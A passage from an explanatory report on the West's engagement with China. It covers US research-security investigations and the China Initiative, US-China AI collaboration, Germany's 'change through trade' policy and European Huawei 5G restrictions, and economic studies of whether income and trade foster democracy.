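| Jian Sun | ResNet co-author | Chief scientist of Megvii |
| Kaiming He | ResNet lead author | Facebook, then professor at MIT |

Critics say Microsoft trained its country's competitors, and some people who built surveillance systems. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory's researchers had written three papers with people affiliated with China's military-run National University of Defense Technology. Microsoft's defenders reply that the laboratory published its work openly, gave the company inventions and staff it would not otherwise have had, and helped Google as much as it helped anyone in China. Nobody has measured which country gained more. Many of the scientists trained there would probably have had distinguished careers anyway, but young engineers learn how to choose a problem and run a large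 experiment by working beside people who already can, and open publication doesn't spread that skill nearly as well.

Microsoft itself grew warier. *The New York Times* reported in January 2024 that Microsoft executives had been debating whether the laboratory could continue. The company had already barred the laboratory's researchers from work on quantum computing and facial recognition, and moved some of them to Vancouver. Microsoft said it remained committed to the laboratory. IBM closed its Chinese research operations in August 2024.

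### The evidence for the security case

Congress began restricting scientific cooperation with China well before the China policy of 2017. In April 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, a longtime critic of China's human rights record, secured a ban on NASA and the White House science office spending money on bilateral work with China without specific permission from Congress. GAO found that the science office, which ran the American side of the 1979 agreement, broke the law within weeks by spending about $3,500 on hosting Chinese officials. That November the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2011) held a hearing on the two agencies' cooperation with what its chairman called "communist China". Wolf's ban is one of the clearer cases in which anger over Chinese repression, together with fear of espionage, directly restricted technology ties.

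By 2018 the argument was mostly about theft and the military. *Prepared Testimony of Michael Wessel* (Wessel, 2018) described foreign efforts to extract research from American universities to the House Science Committee. Wessel testified as a member of the commission that Congress had set up during the PNTR debate. That year Alex Joske, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, counted more than 2,500 Chinese military scientists and engineers whom the army had sent to universities abroad since 2007. Some had hidden their military posts behind civilian-sounding institutions.

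Intelligence services can use academic invitations to approach foreign engineers. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, had a university in Nanjing invite a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk. Xu paid the engineer's expenses and later asked for details of the company's jet engine fan blades. American agents lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. A jury in Ohio convicted him, and in 2022 he received a 20-year prison sentence.

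But most of what worries security officials is legal. Strider Technologies, an intelligence company, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, had returned to research posts in China, where some contributed to work on missiles and submarines. In 2024 the Republican staff of the House committee on China alleged that hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants had helped Beijing advance technologies such as hypersonic weapons, AI and semiconductors, according to Kharon's *House Committee China Exploiting American Educational Partnerships to Advance Military Tech*. The staff relied heavily on counts of papers that Pentagon-funded Americans had written with Chinese colleagues. Stoff (2025), a former government analyst of Chinese technology acquisition, told senators that both agencies and universities had failed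 to address the problem.

Such counts show who worked with whom, but not what China learned. Anyone can read a published paper, so any loss lies in the know-how and equipment that partners shared during the research. The case for a loss is strong where the partner belongs to a military university or has concealed an affiliation, but weak for an ordinary joint paper in biology or mathematics.

### The China Initiative

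In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department program to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department published no full list of its cases, so three journalists at *MIT Technology Review* compiled one in 2021. They found 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Roughly a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted, and many of the rest were abroad and out of reach. Nearly 90 percent of all defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned what prosecutors called research integrity, usually a scientist's failure to tell an American funder about Chinese money or posts.

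Funders have good reason to want to know whether a scientist has a second employer, since one who hides it may be getting paid twice for the same work. But prosecutors had to prove that the scientist lied deliberately and that the lie mattered to the funder, and in court they often could not.

| Scientist | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State | Hid Chinese grants while using US health funds | Pleaded guilty; 37 months in prison |
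| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lied about a Chinese recruitment contract; tax offenses | Convicted; six months of home confinement |
| Anming Hu, Tennessee | Hid a Chinese post from NASA | Jury deadlocked; judge acquitted him |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hid Chinese ties from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| Franklin Tao, Kansas | Hid a Chinese post | Convicted; judges overturned every count by 2024 |

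Chinese Americans had warned of this early. The Committee of 100's *Red Scare 2.0* (2019) notes that President Trump reportedly told dinner guests that "every student" from China was a spy, and quotes Senator Ron Wyden's warning against targeting descendants of recent immigrants. The Biden administration ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, said he had found no racial bias in its cases, but that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

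Far more scientists lost their jobs without a trial. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, asked universities about staff it suspected of hiding foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that NIH had questioned the conduct of 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. Universities, which depend on NIH grants, rarely resisted. The scientists had few of the protections that Hu and Tao had in court.

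### What the investigations did to science

Several groups of economists and political scientists have tried to measure the damage. Most use the same method, which compares two changes over time:

effect = (change for scientists tied to China) − (change for similar scientists tied to other countries)

The subtraction removes whatever affected everybody, such as a general slowdown in publishing.

In a 2024 paper, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and two colleagues studied American life scientists using publications from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began, the productivity of scientists who had worked with colleagues in China fell relative to that of scientists who had worked with other foreigners. The decline was clearer when Jia and her colleagues accounted for citations, and it was largest in fields that had relied most on NIH money and Chinese partners. The pandemic makes the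 results for the last two years harder to interpret, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries did.

Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and two co-authors found that before the pandemic, between 2016 and 2019, graduate students with Chinese names became 16 percent less likely to enroll in an American doctoral program, and those who did enroll became 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States afterward. Many went to other English-speaking countries. The economists also estimated that the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent.

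Chinese science also suffered. Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had American co-authors with others who had European ones. After 2018 the average quality of the first group's work fell, most steeply for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. If the aim was to slow China down, this was a modest success. Flynn and Glennon's team found that Chinese scientists sharply reduced their citations of American work, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. Yet the average output of scientists in China did not fall.

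Surveys show why some scientists drew back. In 2021 the Committee of 100 and the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 scientists at leading American universities. About 42 percent of those of Chinese descent felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with about 9 percent of the others. The following winter, the Asian American Scholar Forum surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese descent. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. The forum is an advocacy group, and people with a grievance were more likely to answer, so these shares are probably too high for the whole profession.

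Researchers who consider leaving also may not go. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. The main loss may be the next generation of students, who never came to the United States.

### A narrower agreement and tighter rules

The 1979 US-China science and technology agreement came up for renewal in August 2023. Critics in Congress wanted to end it, and the two governments extended it twice, for six months each time, according to the Chinese government (2024). It lapsed on August 27, 2024. That December, they agreed on a new five-year term, backdated to the day of the lapse (Caixin Global, *Decades-Old Research Pact Survives China-U.S. Tensions*, 2025). The State Department announced the renewal (Hall, *US and China sign five-year amended Science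 and Technology Agreement*, 2024).

The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and leaves out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds rules on researchers' safety and on each side's access to the other's data. In 1979 the two governments had promised only their "best efforts" to provide such access, and American officials had since complained that China withheld data and samples, most seriously during the pandemic. Washington had assumed that Chinese agencies would adopt the habits of open science through practice, and it now made those habits conditions of the agreement.

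The second Trump administration then restricted Chinese researchers and students directly. NIH cut off institutions in China from its protected databases of patient data in April 2025, and in September NASA barred Chinese citizens from its facilities and networks. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Two weeks later Trump included Chinese students' access to American colleges in a trade deal with Beijing, and in August he said that 600,000 of them would be welcome, arguing that weaker American colleges would fail without them. Califano had made that point more politely to Deng in 1979, and neither he nor Trump mentioned democracy.

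The House passed a further measure that would have denied federal research money to scientists who worked with institutions tied to China and other adversaries, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill in December 2025 after university scientists protested. Several universities had already closed their joint institutes with Chinese universities. Georgia Tech withdrew from its partnership with Tianjin University in 2024, and the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in early 2025. European governments have also tightened their research rules.

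### How much joint AI research remains

American and Chinese researchers wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010, according to Stanford University's AI Index, and no other pair of countries wrote as many. But the total grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest annual rate of the period.

In January 2026 *Wired* published a count of papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025, 141, or about 2.7 percent, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. The share in 2024 was 3 percent, so direct collaboration was small but roughly steady. The count does not cover work in company laboratories that is never presented at a conference.

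Each country's researchers rely on the other's work much more than these numbers suggest. *Wired* found Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, in 106 papers with Chinese authors, and Alibaba's Qwen models in 63 with American ones. American laboratories also rely on people from China. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the strongest AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. China needs American training less than it did. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the scientists behind DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American investors in early 2025, had never studied or worked abroad.

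In March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS said they could not accept papers from organizations on various American government lists, a rule that would have excluded Huawei and SenseTime. China's main state-backed science association said it would stop paying for researchers to attend, and others threatened a boycott. Within days the organizers withdrew the rule, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and went back to barring only the much smaller group of organizations under full financial sanctions.

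## Huawei and Europe's "change through trade"

European governments made a similar bet on China, which Germans summed up in the slogan *Wandel durch Handel*, or "change through trade". The slogan adapts a Cold War formula from when West Germany was looking for a way to deal with the communist government in East Berlin.

### The Cold War original

In July 1963, two years after East Germany built the Berlin Wall, Egon Bahr, the spokesman for West Berlin mayor Willy Brandt, proposed a policy of "change through rapprochement". His speech, *Change through Rapprochement* (Bahr, 1963), described the Wall as a sign of the communist regime's "anxiety and urge for self-preservation". Bahr thought that if the West could ease that anxiety, the regime might come to see a looser border as a tolerable risk. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, he was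 responding to a speech on peace that President Kennedy had given about four weeks earlier.

Bahr's reasoning was almost the opposite of Clinton's, which relied on growing pressure. Bahr expected a regime to concede more when it felt safer. This could explain why the rulers might agree to change, but only to changes that left them in power.

Brandt became chancellor in 1969 and negotiated treaties with Moscow, Warsaw and East Berlin, a policy known as *Ostpolitik* (eastern policy). In 1970 German companies also agreed to supply pipes to the Soviet Union in exchange for natural gas. Journeys into East Germany rose from just over a million a year in the late 1960s to about six million after 1972. When the Wall fell in 1989, many Germans gave Ostpolitik part of the credit. Skeptics gave more credit to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and to East Germany's failing economy, which West German loans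 had helped prop up in the 1980s.

*Chinas Wandel durch Handel* (2022), from the research institute of the asset manager Flossbach von Storch, blames later disappointment on a confusion between two ideas. Trade does change an economy, but Bahr had proposed a political strategy, and Western politicians came to expect its results from trade alone. The paper adds that they did not listen to Deng Xiaoping, or did not take him seriously, when he declared in 1979 that the party's leadership was beyond question.

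### Whether German leaders believed it

European officials did put the hope in writing. In 1998 the European Commission, the EU's executive, listed support for China's transition to an "open society" among its aims. Two years later Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government agreed with Beijing to hold regular talks on the rule of law. But Schröder also campaigned to lift the arms embargo Europe had imposed after Tiananmen.

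His successor, Angela Merkel, received the Dalai Lama in 2007 and accepted months of frozen relations with Beijing as a result. She also led large trade delegations. *Angela Merkel and China* (Larres, 2015) treats her policy as a continuation of Ostpolitik. It reports that more than 20 companies joined her eighth visit as chancellor, when the two sides concluded 13 major economic agreements. In 2022, while defending her record, Merkel said she had never believed in change through trade with Russia, only in connection through trade. She was not talking about China.

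Most likely, many German politicians believed in "change through trade" sincerely but loosely, and seldom let it get in the way of sales. Volkswagen, which came to sell about 40 percent of its cars in China, opened a factory in Xinjiang's capital in 2013. It kept the factory through the mass detentions that began in 2017 and sold it only in 2024.

German manufacturers were among the first to publicly give up the idea. In January 2019 their main lobby, the Federation of German Industries (BDI), wrote that the theory of China converging with liberal market economies was no longer tenable. Its members earned a great deal in China and had little to gain from offending Beijing, so the statement is good evidence that German business had once taken convergence seriously. Like USTR a year earlier, the BDI objected to state control of the economy rather than the absence of elections.

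Two months later, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief called China a partner for cooperation and negotiation, an economic competitor, and a "systemic rival promoting alternative models of governance". With the last phrase, they dropped the expectation that China would adopt European models, although the EU kept trading and negotiating with China.

### Why operators bought Huawei equipment

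By then Huawei equipment was already in much of Europe's mobile network. BT, Britain's largest telecom company, had chosen Huawei as a supplier in 2005, and others followed. Huawei's prices were low, and Chinese state banks offered its customers generous credit. Its engineering was also good, and from 2008 it sold base stations, the radio units on masts and rooftops, that could run several generations of mobile service at once.

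Those base stations made it expensive to switch suppliers. Operators built their first 5G services on top of 4G equipment, and equipment from different makers often does not work together. An operator that chose another supplier for 5G might therefore have to replace 4G equipment that still worked. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated that Chinese companies had supplied 59 percent of Germany's 5G radio equipment by 2022.

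The security objection was about who controlled the supplier. A mobile network has a core, which directs calls and data and stores customers' details, and an access network of base stations, which connects phones to the core. The supplier sends software updates to both and may maintain them remotely. A government that could give the supplier orders might use these updates to spy, or to shut a network down in a crisis. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Huawei has always said it has never received such an order and would refuse one.

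No European government has published proof that Huawei deliberately built a means of spying into its equipment. But testing can't settle the matter, because a later update could change equipment that passes today. Bitkom (2019), the German digital industry's association, asked the government to apply the same technical criteria to every manufacturer. That was a fair way to find badly made products, but it could not address who controls the company.

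### Britain's two decisions in 2020

Britain had tried harder than any other European country to manage the risk by testing. From 2010 Huawei paid for a center in Banbury, near Oxford, where cleared staff examined its products under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the center's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. It blamed the defects on poor software engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

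In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government kept Huawei out of the network core and limited it to 35 percent of the access network. In March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament rebelled against this compromise. In May the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, cutting the company off from chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that it could not vouch for equipment built with replacement chips. On July 14 the government banned purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that the January and July decisions together would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

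China's new security law for Hong Kong, which took effect two weeks before the announcement, had hardened opinion in Parliament. Still, ministers officially attributed the reversal to an American sanction and did not argue that trade had failed to liberalize China.

### Russian gas and the strategy of 2023

Germany reacted more strongly to a shock from Russia. In 2021 it got about 55 percent of its imported gas from Russia, and it had supported a second Baltic pipeline, Nord Stream 2, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and by September had stopped sending gas through the first Nord Stream pipeline. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Germany's president and a former foreign minister, admitted that holding on to Nord Stream 2 had been a mistake.

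Trade had not made Russia freer or deterred it from war. It had also given Moscow a way to pressure its customers, a danger that supporters of change through trade had discussed much less. German officials applied this lesson about dependence to Huawei. A 2023 review found that the 5G networks relied heavily on Chinese manufacturers, and the Interior Ministry judged this a danger to public security, according to a paper from the German parliament (Bundestag, 2024). The paper cites a *Handelsblatt* article whose headline described Berlin as trying to prevent a second Nord Stream.

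In July 2023 the German government published its first China strategy, writing that "China has changed" and that Germany's approach had to change as well. The government kept the EU's description of China as partner, competitor and systemic rival. It rejected a general break in trade but promised to reduce dependence on China in critical areas, a policy it called "de-risking". Companies that relied heavily on China would have to carry more of the risk themselves. The strategy contained few binding measures, and the government intended to carry it out without extra spending.

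### Germany's slow phase-out

German law had allowed the Federal Ministry of the Interior to ban risky components since 2021. The ministry instead negotiated contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, which it announced in *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024). The resulting deadlines are looser than Britain's.

| Decision | What must go | Deadline |
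|---|---|---|
| Britain, July 2020 | All Huawei equipment in 5G networks | End of 2027 |
| Germany, July 2024 | Huawei and ZTE parts in 5G cores | End of 2026 |
| Germany, July 2024 | Their critical management systems in the rest of the 5G network | End of 2029 |

An earlier German proposal would have set October 2026 for the second step, according to another Bundestag paper. The first step required little of the operators. heise online's *5G networks* reports that Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica had begun replacing Huawei in their core networks years before, and that it played hardly any role there by 2024. The second step covers the software that manages antennas and base stations, so the companies could keep the Huawei hardware.

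The government now wants to go further. dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026) reports that the Federal Network Agency, the telecom regulator, plans to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical, which would let the Interior Ministry ban Huawei and ZTE from the largest part of the network. The agency argues that base stations perform central security functions and that a failure could spread beyond one region. Every network operator told it the plan was disproportionate. The agency has not set a date, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost. Semlali (2026), in *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, adds that the ministry wants to keep critical parts made by risky manufacturers out of 6G from the start, which would be much cheaper than removing them later.

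### The EU's proposal on high-risk suppliers

In 2020 EU members agreed on the 5G toolbox, a voluntary set of measures that included limits on high-risk suppliers. By mid-2023 only ten of the 27 countries had used such limits. The uneven results frustrated officials in Brussels for years (Euronews, 2026), and on January 20, 2026, the Commission proposed making the limits compulsory in a revised Cybersecurity Act.

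Under the original draft, the Commission could designate a country as a cyber security risk and then restrict equipment from suppliers based there or under its control. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that "control" meant a decisive influence over a company, direct or through intermediaries, and that having executive management in the country would also count. A Chinese supplier could not escape the rule simply by setting up a European subsidiary. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that mobile operators would have 36 months after the list of high-risk suppliers is published to remove those suppliers' parts from key assets.

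In September the European Parliament moved to cut the period to two years, while Spain wanted four, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026). The member governments asked for a flexible deadline based on the level of risk, the state of each network and the alternatives available, as Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports.

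Seventeen telecom executives, including the heads of Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, warned in an open letter that replacement could cost up to €40 billion, according to *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Their companies would have to pay, so they had reason to choose a high figure, but replacing the equipment would still take substantial work. The Austrian operator Drei estimates its own cost at several hundred million euros for several thousand mobile sites, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026).

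In late November 2026 the member governments dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to a Politico report cited by Kitson (2026) in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. Kitson adds that regulators would still be able to ban individual companies. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken Europe's influence. The retreat may make little practical difference to Huawei, but a new Chinese supplier gains more because regulators would have to make a separate case against it.

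### Limits on research

European governments also became warier of scientific exchange. In 2022 a group of European newsrooms counted almost 3,000 papers that researchers in Europe had written with scientists from Chinese military institutions, most of them at the National University of Defense Technology. This count has the same weakness as the American counts of joint papers.

Britain required students from most countries to obtain security clearance for sensitive technical subjects, and in 2021 it extended the rule to visiting researchers. In 2023 the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany stopped accepting researchers whose only funding came from the China Scholarship Council, a Chinese state body that asks its scholars to pledge loyalty to the state. The EU barred Chinese organizations from the parts of its Horizon research program closest to commercial products, and for 2026–27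 it also barred them from several sensitive fields, including AI. In 2024 EU governments adopted common guidelines on research security, but each country decides how strictly to apply them. Europe had no equivalent of the China Initiative's wave of prosecutions, and most of its restrictions apply to institutions and projects.

### Why Europe moved later, and the new trade missions

American and European officials both argued that Chinese law could force suppliers to spy, that dependence on China gave Beijing leverage, and that state support made competition unfair. American officials added military rivalry in the Pacific, which mattered much less to German officials. American pressure was also a major reason for the Dutch limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China.

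Some European countries restricted Huawei early. Sweden banned it from new 5G networks in October 2020, three months after Britain's decision, and France began limiting its operators' licenses for Huawei equipment the same year. Germany and Spain, the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers, held back. Spain still intends to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026).

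Cost explains much of the delay. Huawei had sold equipment mainly to small rural operators in the United States, so a ban there was comparatively cheap. China could also punish European exporters. In December 2019 its ambassador in Berlin warned of consequences if Germany excluded Huawei, and pointed out how many German cars Chinese customers bought. After Sweden's ban, the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson lost most of its share of the Chinese 5G market. Some Germans also distrusted American warnings about Huawei because American intelligence had monitored Merkel's phone.

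Many European leaders have recently returned to Beijing with executives. President Emmanuel Macron of France went in December 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer of Britain in January 2026 and Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany in February. China became Germany's largest trading partner again in 2025, according to another Bundestag paper, but Germany ran a trade deficit with China of nearly €90 billion.

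These visits revived the pursuit of trade but not the goal of changing China. The leaders sought orders, investment and access to the Chinese market, and Macron said after his return that he had threatened tariffs if China did not reduce its trade surplus with Europe. Relations soon worsened again. A meeting between Beijing and Brussels planned for June 23 was postponed without warning (Bermingham, *Have trade tensions scuppered EU-China talks ahead of tough Brussels decisions?*, 2026). In November the German military banned Chinese drones, citing data security (Hürriyet Daily News, *German military bans Chinese-made drones*, 2026).

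In September the German government was also drafting measures to reduce its dependence on China, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). The options included new tariffs, tighter export controls and compulsory joint ventures. European governments had objected for years to China's own joint-venture requirements for foreign companies.

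## What studies of trade, income and democracy found

Engagement was a reasonable gamble if growth and trade usually make countries democratic, even though it failed in China. Otherwise, the officials who relied on that pattern were wrong about other countries as well as China. Economists have tested the claim on more than a hundred countries, but the best studies appeared years after Congress voted on PNTR.

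### Lipset's claim and Rowen's date

The claim is the modernization theory that Joseph Nye cited in defense of engagement. Its classic statement is a 1959 article by the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who observed that richer countries tended to be democracies. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) quotes his argument that industry, cities, wealth and education grow together and bring with them "the political correlate of democracy".

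Presidents never said when they expected China to become a democracy, but Henry Rowen, a Stanford economist and former Pentagon official, forecast in *The National Interest* in 1996 that it would be one by about 2015. In a short version for the Hoover Institution, he noted that richer countries were generally freer, apart from those with oil. If China kept growing fast, he wrote, it would reach an income of about $7,000 per person by 2015, a level at which democracy had proved stable everywhere. He therefore advised Washington to make China's normal trade status permanent and put no extra obstacles in the way of its entry to the WTO. He described a deal, better left unspoken, in which "Washington bets that a rich China will become democratic".

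The argument has a gap, because evidence that democracies survive above a certain income does not show that dictatorships end there. Rowen's forecast was also more modest than its headline. He expected China to score about 33 out of 100 for freedom in 2015, the same as Taiwan in 1984. He took his scores from Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties in every country each year.

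Five years later, Rowen (2001), in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, recalculated Chinese incomes and moved the date to 2020. He now said he meant a rating of at least "Partly Free", the middle of Freedom House's three categories. Rowen (2007), in *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?*, moved the date back to 2015 and added that China would be fully "Free" by 2025.

Rowen's 2001 forecast assumed that China's economy would grow 4.5 percent a year per person, but growth averaged about 8 percent until the pandemic. Freedom House still rates China "Not Free". *The Longest March* (2018) reran Rowen's model and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030–35 at the earliest. On that calculation, the missed date does not refute the theory, but forecasts for China that have ranged from 2015 to 2035 are of little use to a government making plans.

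### Comparing each country with itself

Richer countries tend to be more democratic, but this does not show that one causes the other. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but some older difference between them could explain both. Acemoglu and his colleagues therefore asked whether a country like Colombia becomes more democratic when it becomes richer.

They studied 150 countries from 1960 to 2000 at five-year intervals, using Freedom House's political rights ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified form, their equation is:

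democracy now = α × democracy five years ago + γ × log of income five years ago + country effect + year effect

As in the facial recognition study, the last two terms remove worldwide trends and lasting differences between countries, so γ measures how much a country's level of democracy changes with its own income. The last row of the table shows the long-run change in democracy that γ implies for a country whose income doubles.

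| | Without country effects | With country effects |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| Standard error (margin of uncertainty) | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Eventual gain from doubling income | about 0.17 | about 0.01 |

China's income per person roughly quadrupled between 2001 and 2019. For a rise of that size, the estimate without country effects implies an eventual gain in democracy of about 0.34, a third of the whole scale, while the estimate with country effects implies a gain of about 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

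Acemoglu and colleagues also used past savings rates and the incomes of trading partners to isolate changes in income that a country's politics had probably not caused, and they examined changes over the whole twentieth century. They found no sign that income raised democracy. Over 500 years, however, the countries that grew fastest also became more democratic. They think events such as European colonization set some countries on a path toward wealth and democracy and others toward poverty and dictatorship. Among former colonies, the 500-year link between income and democracy disappeared when they accounted for early institutions and population density in 1500.

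A working paper from Germany's Kiel Institute, *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, argues that this method "must produce insignificant income effects" and that a small change in the procedure reveals a strong effect. The criticism makes sense because country effects discard every lasting difference between rich and poor countries and keep only each country's movements around its own average. If wealth changes politics over generations, the method discards most of its influence.

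Acemoglu and his colleagues concede that controlling for country effects removes much of the variation in the data and can magnify the effect of errors, and that income might affect democracy over very long periods. Their basic estimate is also too imprecise to rule out the older figure of 0.072, though several of their other estimates do rule it out.

The dispute matters more for Lipset's theory than for the bet on China. An effect that takes several generations could still prove Lipset right, but no one could have counted on it to appear within the 15 or 20 years that Rowen allowed.

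### Trade with democracies

Trade could still spread democracy by some route other than income. This is hard to test because governments that hold free elections often open their markets at about the same time, and either change could be causing the other. In *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy* (2024; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Tabellini and Magistretti used the history of air freight to get around this problem.

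1. **Jets made air freight cheap.** Shipping goods by air cost about a tenth as much in 2004 as in 1955, while the cost of shipping by sea fell much less.
2. **Some pairs of countries gained more than others.** Japan and China are about as close by sea as by air, so jets did little for trade between them. Ships from Japan to France travel much farther than planes do, so jets brought those two countries closer.
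3. **Distance predicts trade.** For each five-year period, Tabellini and Magistretti estimated how strongly air and sea distances affected trade between each pair of countries. They used these estimates to predict every country's trade with democracies and, separately, with autocracies.
4. **The prediction replaces the choice.** They then measured how democracy responded to the part of trade that followed these predictions. A government can choose its trade policy but not its distance from France, so its politics could not have caused that part.

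The study covered 116 countries from 1960 to 2015 and used a democracy scale that runs from −10 to 10. An 80 percent increase in trade with democracies, relative to the size of the economy, raised a country's score by about 4 points, the gap between Malaysia and Canada in 2010. Trade with democracies raised scores only in countries that started as autocracies, and trade with autocracies had no detectable effect.

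This is the best evidence for the bet, but it supports a different mechanism from Clinton's. He expected people to demand a say once they no longer depended on the state for a living. Tabellini and Magistretti found that growth, education and a stronger middle class did not explain their result. The effect came from imports rather than exports, especially consumer and cultural goods from democracies that were growing quickly and spent more on public services. They conclude that people in autocracies came to think better of democracy when they saw what democratic countries produced.

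China's boom fit that mechanism poorly because it was known for exports, and the government restricted the imports most likely to carry political ideas. After joining the WTO, China admitted only 20 foreign films a year on terms that gave their makers a share of ticket sales, and it raised the limit to 34 in 2012.

The average effect is also weak evidence about China. Tabellini and Magistretti's method predicts only a small increase in China's trade with democracies, because China's trade boom depended much more on its own reforms and on container ships than on jets. Their estimate therefore comes mostly from other places, such as Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and many African countries. An average of 4 points could also include countries that did not change.

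The size of the effect also warrants caution. It is roughly ten times what a simple comparison of trade and democracy gives. Tabellini and Magistretti suggest that the simple comparison is biased downward, and that air freight mainly affected countries with more room to become democratic. Democracy scores rose by about 1.7 points within ten years of a country's first large predicted increase in trade with democracies, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

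### China's record beside South Korea's and Taiwan's

China became much richer after 2001 without gaining political rights. The incomes below are World Bank figures in dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Freedom House's older ratings run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), with political rights listed before civil liberties. Its newer scores run up to 100.

| Year | Income per person | Freedom House |
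|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about $1,050 | 7 and 6 |
| 2011 | about $5,600 | 7 and 6 |
| 2017 | about $8,800 | 7 and 6; 14 out of 100 |
| 2019 | about $10,100 | 10 out of 100 |
| 2024 | about $13,300 | 9 out of 100 |

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* leaves China's score at 9. China gets −2 of a possible 40 points for political rights. This score can be negative because Freedom House deducts points when a government deliberately changes a region's ethnic makeup.

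A dollar buys more in China than in the United States, so China reached the usual thresholds earlier than these incomes suggest. Hot Air's *Five ways China could become a democracy* (2013) excerpts an article that put China's income at about $9,100 per person after adjusting for prices. The article placed China well inside a "zone of democratic transition" because few autocracies without oil had lasted once income per person passed $6,000.

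Bush and Rowen had South Korea and Taiwan in mind as models. In 1987, when South Korea's income was about $3,500 per person (nearly $10,000 in 2024 prices), mass protests forced its military-backed government to accept a free presidential election. Taiwan lifted martial law the same year and held its first direct presidential election in March 1996. Lee Teng-hui won with 54 percent of the vote, according to The Wilson Quarterly. Taiwan News (2026) reports that Freedom House now gives Taiwan a score of 93 out of 100.

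But Taiwan and South Korea had both started out freer than China. By Rowen's figures, Taiwan's freedom score was 25 in 1973 and South Korea's was 33 in 1974, while China's was zero when he made his forecast. Both already held elections, however unfair, that opposition politicians could build on. Both also depended on the United States for their defense, so American disapproval could hurt them in a way it could not hurt Beijing.

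### Why China took a different path

Party control of business is a common explanation for why China didn't liberalize. Noah Millman argues in Persuasion's *Why China Didn’t Liberalize* that the party became so embedded in private companies that getting ahead still depends on its support. In 2002 it formally opened membership to private entrepreneurs, so the people Clinton expected to press for change could join the party instead. These ties make a revolt by business owners unlikely, but they can't be the whole explanation. South Korea's largest companies had grown on state-directed loans, and Taiwan's ruling party owned a business empire, yet both countries democratized.

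Millman also doubts that a country with four times America's population would ever have settled for a junior place in an American-led order. This explains why foreign pressure had little effect, but not why Chinese citizens didn't win more political freedom for themselves. India, which is about as populous, was far poorer than China is now when it began holding competitive national elections in the early 1950s.

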